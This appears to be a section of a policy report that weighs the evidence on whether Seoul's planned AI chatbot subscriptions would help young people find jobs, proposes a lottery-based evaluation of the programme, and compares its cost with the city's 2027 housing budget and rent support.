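### Whether AI helps people get jobs

No published trial seems to have given job seekers a paid AI subscription and then checked whether they found work. The closest evidence is about job applications. In April 2023, the website Freelancer introduced a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) compared workers with and without the tool, and found that those with it sent much better tailored letters, with some evidence that they also got more replies from employers.

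Even if the tool caused the replies, this helps Oh's case only a little, because a free chatbot can write a cover letter. And when every applicant has a well-tailored letter, employers learn less from reading one and may rely more on experience, which young people lack.

A Swiss trial should produce better evidence on training. *Using Generative AI Well* (Brenøe and Thieme, 2026) describes a plan to study 74 schools with about 2,200 students. All the students will get the usual training in how to apply for apprenticeships, and half the schools, chosen at random, will also get a 90-minute workshop on using AI. Volunteers will rate the students' applications and mock interviews, and official records will show who found a place in further education or vocational training. The trial runs until the end of 2028. The researchers expect to be able to detect a rise in placements only if it is at least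 about six percentage points, which would be a remarkably large effect for a 90-minute workshop.

Korean research on job training is older or has no random assignment, and its results conflict. *국가 주도 AI·디지털 직업훈련의 효과성 분석* (손승진) found that 68.3% of 208 people who had completed government-led AI and digital training at one private institution had jobs, but it is not known how many would have found work without the training. *취업 직전 직업훈련 경험이 일자리에 미치는 영향* (김수원) found that young job seekers who had taken training were less likely to be employed than those who had not. *직업훈련이 직업의 질에 미치는 영향* (박, 최 and 최, 2024) found that training improved the quality of graduates' first jobs by 9.4% on an objective index.

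Training probably appears to reduce people's chances of work because those who struggle to find a job are more likely to sign up for a course. Researchers can try to correct for this with statistics, as 박, 최 and 최 did, but they have to guess at differences between people that they cannot observe. The city academy's 86% employment rate is biased in the opposite direction, because the academy selected its students.

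Training also cannot create good jobs where there are none. Oduro and Akanegbu (2026), in *(404) Job Not Found*, describe American workers, many from disadvantaged backgrounds, who take AI courses to enter the field and end up in short-term, badly paid work. Others are too busy getting by to finish a course. Seoul's disadvantaged applicants may also struggle to finish, particularly those who already work long hours.

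A Danish study gives a rough idea of how AI use has affected people who already have jobs. According to the database Empirical Economics of AI, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and could rule out effects of more than 1% on earnings and hours. This is evidence against the idea that AI skills quickly lead to higher pay. But the data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work, and Danish wages may adjust slowly because unions negotiate many of them.

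### Fewer jobs for beginners

Oh's argument that the city must act now depends partly on the job market, which is bad for young Koreans. *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, a 2025 Bank of Korea study by Samil Oh and Jinsu Han, used national pension records to count jobs held by people aged 15 to 29. The number fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025, and 208,000 of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in exposed industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*.

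When the bank updated the figures in August 2026, the loss since mid-2022 had grown to 285,000 jobs, 268,000 of them (94%) in exposed industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment*. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in IT services and 27.4% in publishing, the news agency IANS reported (2026).

The pattern fits the idea that AI does work firms used to give beginners but cannot easily replace older workers' experience, though it does not prove this. The count starts in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies had been hiring heavily after the pandemic. Korea also has fewer young people every year and a large generation now in its fifties, so some of the change would have happened without AI. But a shrinking population alone would not explain why nearly all of the net loss was in industries exposed to AI.

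The timing is also less clear than the totals suggest. Exposed industries lost about 69,000 youth jobs a year up to July 2025 and about 60,000 in the following eleven months. AI improved greatly over those four years, but the losses did not speed up much, if at all. MLex's *AI accelerates shifts behind South Korean youth job losses, central bank says* (2026) reports that the bank described AI as speeding up changes already under way, which is a more cautious claim than that AI caused the losses.

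The Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost... Half from 'High AI Exposure' Sectors* reported that 191,362 fewer young people were in work in July 2026 than a year earlier. Information and communications lost 74,517 young workers, the industry's largest fall in data going back to 2014, and professional, scientific and technical services lost 23,640. Together these industries account for 51.3% of the fall. The rest came from other industries, so AI is unlikely to be the only reason young people are struggling. The Korea Times' *Young professionals squeezed as AI reshapes white-collar job market* (2026) reported that in December 2025, employment in professional services was down by about 30,000 among people aged 25 to 29 and by a similar number among those aged 30 to 34, whom the city's programme would exclude.

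American evidence is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of workers and found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, notably software development and customer service. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, cites their work as a sign that AI may be reducing demand for new hires. The institute put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

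In August 2026 the same researchers found no notable rise in overall unemployment that they could attribute to AI, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Total employment had grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations. The two findings are compatible because an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) lists other work that found little effect, including research at Yale's Budget Lab that found no meaningful link between an industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs up to August 2025. But a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, so layoffs are a poor measure of harm to beginners.

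Even if AI is the main cause of the Korean losses, subscriptions will help only if better AI skills would lead firms to hire more young people. A law firm that stops hiring juniors because AI can summarise its documents, for example, has no reason to start again just because a graduate is very good with AI.

It is doubtful that AI access and training help young people find work, because a lack of AI skills is unlikely to be the main reason they have lost jobs. Young people in IT services are probably among the best AI users in Korea, and their jobs have disappeared faster than most.

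Oh could reply that when there are fewer jobs, every advantage matters more to each applicant, and that a poor graduate should not be the one without AI. That supports his case on fairness, but not his claim that the programme would help the economy grow. Better evidence for the growth claim would be vacancies that employers cannot fill because applicants lack AI skills. The city could ask the companies in its internship programme how many such vacancies they have.

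### Estonia and Singapore

Estonia ties access to AI more closely to teaching. Its AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe), which began in September 2025, provides tools including ChatGPT Edu and trains teachers to build AI into their lessons. The plan for the first year covered about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers, with vocational schools and a new year group to follow in 2026. The government and private companies share the cost.

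Singapore's scheme is for adults and is closer to Seoul's. In its February 2026 budget, the government promised Singaporeans who take selected AI courses six months of free access to premium AI tools, half as long as Seoul's plan offers.

Neither government seems to have published results that compare participants with similar people outside the scheme. This would be hard in Estonia, because the programme covers whole year groups at once and leaves few similar pupils outside it. In Singapore, people who choose to take an AI course are probably keener on AI than those who don't, which could skew a comparison. Both schemes show that a government can offer teaching along with AI access, but they don't yet show that the teaching helps people learn or find work.

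Seoul has not said whether its own training would be compulsory. A rule like Singapore's would help a city with a tight budget pay for fewer idle accounts, because someone who won't sit through a two-hour class is less likely to use a subscription well.

Requiring a full course before giving young people a subscription would exclude some of the people the programme is for. Someone with two part-time jobs may have no time for classes, and someone who has withdrawn from social life may not want to attend them. A short online lesson before the account opens would exclude far fewer people. Many would click through it without paying attention, but it would cost almost nothing, and the city could find out whether it helped.

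### A lottery Seoul could run

If applicants outnumber places and the city chooses among them by lottery, it could measure whether a paid subscription helps people who can already use a free chatbot. No published study seems to have measured this.

Before the draw, every applicant would answer a few questions about their work, education, family income and current use of AI, including whether they pay for it. A random sample would also take the short test from Seoul Learn AI. The city could divide some applicants at random into four groups. The first would get the subscription and the training, the second only the subscription, the third the training with a free chatbot, and the fourth neither until the following year. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show the effect of the subscription alone. If the third group did as well as the first, the city could stop paying for subscriptions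 and spend the money on teaching.

The groups need not be large relative to the programme. Suppose 60% of applicants without a place have a job a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 62%, the city would need about 9,400 people in each group, or fewer than 40,000 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on a skills test would take about 1,600 people in each group.

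To measure skills, the city would have to test people in person, once without AI and once with the same chatbot for everyone. The unaided test would measure what they had learned, and the other how well they could work with AI, which is closer to what many employers want. University grades would be no use for this, for the reasons Chirikov found. If each test cost 30,000 won, 6,400 people could take both for 384 million won, or about 1.4% of the programme's budget.

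Official records would track employment better than a survey. Nigeria's trial lost a large share of its pupils before the final test, and young adults who change phones and addresses would be even harder to follow. The pension records that the Bank of Korea used would cover most people with regular jobs but miss some informal work. To use these records, the city would need applicants' consent and a national agency's cooperation, which it should arrange before applications open.

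The city would also have to count everyone it offered a place, including those who never logged in. If it counted only active users, it would be comparing motivated people with everyone else, and the programme would seem to work even if it had no effect.

Disadvantaged applicants matter most to Oh's case, but if they all get a place straight away, this design has nobody to compare them with. The city could let a random half of them start in spring and the rest in autumn, then compare the two groups just before the second one starts. Oh might object to the wait, given how much he has said about lost time. But signing up half a million people would probably take months anyway, and a random draw is a fair way to decide who goes first.

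A lottery cannot easily show whether winners took jobs that losers would otherwise have got. This could matter a lot with 500,000 subscribers in one city, because winners could do better than losers even if no more people were working overall. To test for this, the city could offer places to a larger share of applicants in some districts than in others, then check whether people without a place did worse in the districts with more winners. The answer would be rough, because Seoul has only 25 districts and people commute between them.

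If fewer people apply than expected, the city could give every applicant a subscription and still randomize who gets the training, much as Gallegos randomized emails. This would test only the training, but it would be cheap enough to repeat several times a year.

Whichever version it chose, the city should ask an outside university to run the study, and publish the study plan before the draw so that nobody could pick the most flattering result afterwards. If the programme opened in April 2027, results for the first six months could be ready while the council reviewed the 2028 budget. Full-year results would come in mid-2028.

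## Housing support and the dispute over its size

Housing, the city's other named priority, would get 2.5094 trillion won in 2027, about 94 times as much as the AI subscription programme. The city says it will supply more public rental homes and help more young people with their rent, while the Democrats say the youth housing budget is falling. Both could be right, because the city's claims are mostly about the number of homes and people helped rather than the amount spent.

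### Where the money goes

The city divides its housing budget into four parts, according to 박 (2026), in *오세훈 시장, 서울 주거안정에 2.5조 편성···정비사업 단축·공공임대 확대*.

| Part of the housing budget | Amount (won) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public housing | 1.1783 trillion | 47.0% |
| "Housing ladder" (주거사다리) | 1.0795 trillion | 43.0% |
| Housing costs of young people and newlyweds | 214.7 billion | 8.6% |
| Private housing supply | 36.9 billion | 1.5% |

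The largest item is 1.1228 trillion won for public rental homes, 김 reported. The city plans to supply 27,200 of them in 2027, up 7.6% from 25,274 in 2026. The budget works out to about 41 million won per home, far too little to build or buy a flat in Seoul. The rest of the cost is presumably covered by national subsidies, borrowing by the city's housing corporation (SH), tenants' deposits and earlier budgets.

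The number of young people receiving rent support would grow much faster, by 39%, from 23,000 to 32,000. Another 75.8 billion won would help young people and newlyweds pay the interest on loans for rental deposits.

The city would spend much less on speeding up private redevelopment. Its fast-track planning scheme (신속통합기획 2.0), in which officials help residents prepare a redevelopment plan, would get 10.8 billion won. Moa Town (모아타운) and Moa Housing (모아주택), which combine small plots in old low-rise neighbourhoods, would get 12.3 billion won. The total of 23.1 billion won is slightly less than the cost of the AI subscription programme.

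### Deposits, rents and who gets help

Korean tenants often need a large sum of money before they can move in. Under a 전세 (jeonse) lease, the tenant gives the landlord a deposit, often more than half the price of the home, and pays no monthly rent. The landlord can use the money during the lease and returns all of it when the lease ends, usually after two years. Under a 월세 (wolse) lease, the tenant pays a smaller deposit and a monthly rent.

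A tenant can usually lower the deposit by paying more rent, or the reverse. For example, a landlord might offer a flat for a deposit of 200 million won and no rent. If the tenant can put down only 50 million, the landlord might convert the other 150 million into rent at 5% a year, or 625,000 won a month. People without savings or well-off parents therefore have to borrow the deposit or pay more every month.

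The interest subsidy helps tenants who borrow. A tenant with a 100 million won loan at 4% owes 4 million won a year in interest. If the city paid two percentage points of that rate, the tenant would owe 2 million won, and 75.8 billion won would cover the city's share of nearly 38,000 such loans for a year.

The rent support is for tenants who pay monthly rent. In the 2025 round, the city paid up to 200,000 won (about $150) a month for up to a year. Applicants had to be aged 19 to 39, own no home and earn no more than 150% of the national median income (about 3.6 million won a month for someone living alone). Generally, their deposit could be at most 80 million won and their monthly rent at most 600,000 won. The terms for 2027 may differ.

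The 2026 round also had an income test. In its guide to appeals, 서울시 (2026) asked rejected applicants for health insurance records and an official statement of their 2025 income. Applicants whose income had since changed a lot, for example because they had found a job, had to document their earnings from February to April 2026. An income test for AI subscriptions would probably require similar paperwork, though the benefit would be worth far less.

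Rents are rising, though the average increase is still modest. Seoul's rents and deposits were 1.7% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, the biggest rise in four years, according to 곽 (2026), in *민주당 "오세훈, 50만호 주택공급 약속하고 4.8만호 그쳐"*. That would add about 10,000 won a month to a rent of 600,000. New tenants may face larger increases, because such averages usually include existing tenants, whose renewal increases are often capped at 5%. In October Oh himself spoke of a worsening rental shortage, according to 김 (2026), in *오세훈 "주택공급, 중단 없이 추진…전월세난 적극 대응"*.

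For a tenant paying 600,000 won, the city's support would cover a third of the rent. Tenants may not keep the full benefit, because landlords could raise rents if they know tenants can pay more. The economist Gabrielle Fack estimated in 2006 that French landlords captured 78% of an increase in housing benefit through higher rents. The effect in Seoul is probably much smaller, since the 32,000 recipients are a small share of the city's tenants and landlords often won't know who gets the money.

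In earlier rounds, the city drew lots when too many eligible people applied. It could measure what the support achieves by comparing the later rents, savings and moves of applicants who won the draw with those of applicants who lost. The city already knows how to run the kind of draw that the AI subscriptions would need.

### Which budget is falling

On 23 November, the Democrats' housing committee called on the city to restore the supply budget to its 2026 level and criticised Oh for a fall in the youth housing budget, 이데일리 reported. No other outlet seems to have covered the statement, and it is unclear which budget lines the committee added up. The word "supply" suggests that the falling lines pay for building or buying homes. They are unlikely to include rent support, since the number of recipients is growing.

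Two schemes are likely candidates. In one, SH buys flats from private owners and lets them cheaply to young people. In the other, Youth Safe Housing (청년안심주택), private developers build rental homes near stations in return for permission to build more densely, and some of the homes become public rentals. On 7 October 서울신문 reported that the supply of purchased flats for young people had fallen steeply since 2022, by nearly 60% on one measure, and that the city had issued no new permits for Youth Safe Housing in two years. If SH is buying fewer flats and developers are not starting new projects, the city may have asked for less money.

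This could happen while the city's own figures rise, because the 27,200 public rentals are for tenants of all ages. If homes for young people fell by 2,000 and other homes rose by 4,000, the total would still go up.

Timing could also explain the difference. If the city pays for each new home in three equal yearly installments, for example, the homes that open in 2027 use money from 2025, 2026 and 2027. Starting fewer homes in 2027 would reduce spending that year, but the number of homes opening would not fall until 2029. The Democrats would then be warning about a real shortage that would not appear in the 2027 supply figure.

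The two sides may also mean different things by housing support. The city can pay more people's rent while building fewer homes for them. A payment of 200,000 won a month helps a tenant but does not increase the number of homes on the market.

According to 김, the city's October announcement compared the numbers of homes and recipients in 2026 and 2027, but did not compare spending in won for any housing item. The council can settle the question because Korean budget documents show each line's amount beside the previous year's. The committee would make a stronger case by publishing the budget lines it counted.

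The city does not seem to have answered the committee directly. When 서울신문 reported the falls in October, the city blamed higher property prices, building costs and interest on developers' loans. It promised to improve the rules and supply more homes in 2026.

If that explanation is right, restoring the budget might not restore the supply. The same money buys fewer flats when prices are high, and a developer who cannot afford a loan will not build even if the city sets money aside. Before restoring the 2026 amount, the council should ask how much of it SH managed to spend. A lawmaker quoted in the same report wanted the city to publish its results at every stage from permits to tenants moving in, which would make this easy to check.

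A fall in the supply budget would be awkward for Oh, who has promised young people a lot of homes. During the campaign he pledged 10,000 studio flats near universities, The Asia Business Daily reported. On 1 July he made youth housing the first promise of his new term, with 74,000 homes by 2030 and more help with rent and maintenance fees, according to *“집 때문에 서울 떠나선 안 돼”... 오세훈 시장, 2030년까지 청년주택 7만4000가구 공급* (강, 2026). If none of these homes existed when he made the promise, the city would need to supply more than 16,000 a year.

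### Private redevelopment or public building

Oh expects most new homes to come from private redevelopment, in which the owners of old buildings replace them with larger ones. 박 reported that Oh wants work to start on 311,000 homes by 2031 and the average project to take 12 years instead of 18.5. The owners and their builders pay most of the cost, and the city mainly helps by approving projects faster.

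Private supply, Oh's main housing policy, gets only 1.5% of the housing money, and doubling that share would not necessarily double the number of homes. Public building depends much more on city spending, so comparing budgets tends to make the Democrats' approach look more serious than Oh's.

In February, Oh called the national government's 29 January housing package "a regression to the past" that relied on ineffective government-led schemes, according to Financial News' *Oh Se-hoon Says "January 29 Measures Are a Step Backward"* (2026). His party says private owners lead more than 90% of Seoul's redevelopment projects. It objects to a Democratic bill that would let only public projects exceed the usual density limit (Financial News, 2026). The party has a point about scale, since a city that neglected private redevelopment would give up most of its possible new homes.

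The Democrats doubt that Oh can meet his housing target. Han Byung-do, the party's leader in the National Assembly, said in August that Oh had promised 500,000 new homes by 2030, but that Seoul completed an average of only 48,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. The headline of 곽's report compares these two figures, which is misleading because the first is a total over several years and the second is an annual average. At 48,000 a year, the city would complete about 430,000 homes of all kinds between 2022 and 2030, about 70,000 short of the target.

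Han's doubts about the new target are stronger. Builders had started 15,000 homes by mid-October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul mayor says to press ahead with housing supply plan* (2026). If those homes count towards the 311,000, builders would need to start about 59,000 a year from 2027 to 2031. Han put the annual average for all kinds of housing between 2022 and 2024 at 41,000.

Progress on the fast-track scheme had also been slow. At a parliamentary audit in October 2025, a Democratic lawmaker criticised Oh's record on housing starts. Only 4 of the scheme's 119 areas had reached project implementation approval, a late step before building, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Only 4 Project Implementation Approvals Out of 119 Shintong Plan Areas*. Oh blamed the previous mayor, under whom the city had cancelled many redevelopment zones. His defence is reasonable because the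 process can take 18 years, but that timeline also means his successors will finish many of the projects he is now promising.

The number of starts also overstates how much housing the city gains, because redevelopment begins by demolishing homes. If a project replaces 700 old flats with 1,000 new ones, the city gains 300. Until the new ones are ready, 700 households need somewhere else to live, which can push up rents nearby. Han raised this in August, and a city council column in 서울신문 made a similar point a week before the budget announcement. The column also argued that SH should concentrate on public rentals and help with housing costs.

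Even a successful redevelopment may not house many young people. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 August, the Democratic lawmaker Kim Nam-geun said new flats in Seoul's redevelopment projects usually sell for 1.5 to 2 billion won. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook agreed that such projects would not easily provide youth housing, 곽 reported. Someone earning 3.6 million won a month, the 2025 income limit for rent support, would have to save all their pay for about 35 to 46 years to buy one of these flats.

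Oh could answer that young people can benefit from the new flats without buying them. A family that moves into one may leave a cheaper home for someone else, and developers often have to provide some public rentals in return for extra density. Both effects are real but slow. A flat started in 2031 may not open until the mid-2030s, when most people now in their late twenties will be well over 30.

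The Democrats want the government to provide more of the homes itself. In August they said they would prioritize young people and newlyweds in their housing plans, 세계일보 reported. In September they discussed putting 6 trillion won into youth housing in the Seoul area, 2 trillion from the national Housing and Urban Fund and 4 trillion from the Future Response Fund, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Discusses Injecting 6 Trillion Won into Youth Housing* (2026). The Future Response Fund is also due to provide the 20 billion won for university students' AI subscriptions. The national government would then be funding both housing and AI, as Oh wants the city to do.

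The two sides disagree about where to build public housing. The government has proposed part of Yongsan Park, a former US military base in central Seoul. Oh opposes flats there, citing a special law on the park, residents' objections and polluted soil. The city has suggested the site of the Tancheon water treatment plant instead, and the Democrats said they would consider both, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party* (2026).

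The Democrats may also take some of Oh's power over redevelopment. Yi (2026) reported in *Lee administration sidelines Seoul mayor in housing push* that the party and the government were considering letting district chiefs approve projects of 500 homes or fewer. That might speed up small projects but would also make it harder to hold the mayor responsible for the 311,000 homes.

### What the AI money would buy

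The AI subscription programme would cost 26.6 billion won, about 2.4% of the money for public rental homes. At the city's average of 41 million won per home, that would add about 640 homes to the planned 27,200. The number may be lower, because SH would have to find the rest of the money for each home.

The 26.6 billion won for AI subscriptions would make a bigger difference to rent support. Each recipient costs the city 2.4 million won (200,000 won a month for twelve months), so the money would pay for about 11,000 more people, raising the total from 32,000 to 43,000. The increase of 9,000 recipients already in the budget costs about 21.6 billion won, so the AI money could more than double the planned expansion.

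Cancelling the programme would not achieve this on its own, because the council needs Oh's consent to increase any other item. The Democrats do not seem to have proposed the swap either. Jung Won-oh, their candidate for mayor, promised in May to pay for youth policies by cutting projects such as the mayor's garden and the river buses, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Jung Won-oh Vows to Prioritize Youth Housing by Cutting Wasteful Budgets*. The plan included 200,000 won a month in rent support and 50,000 places in dormitories and shared housing.

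For the cost of one person's rent support, the city could give about 45 people an AI subscription and some training. The rent support would make an obvious difference to the person who gets it. To match that benefit in total, the subscription would need to be worth only about a forty-fifth as much to each participant, but many already have a free chatbot that may be good enough.

The city could also split the money between AI subscriptions and rent support. If it cut the subscription programme to 100,000 places at the same cost per person, it would save about 21.3 billion won, enough to give a year of rent support to nearly 8,900 more people.
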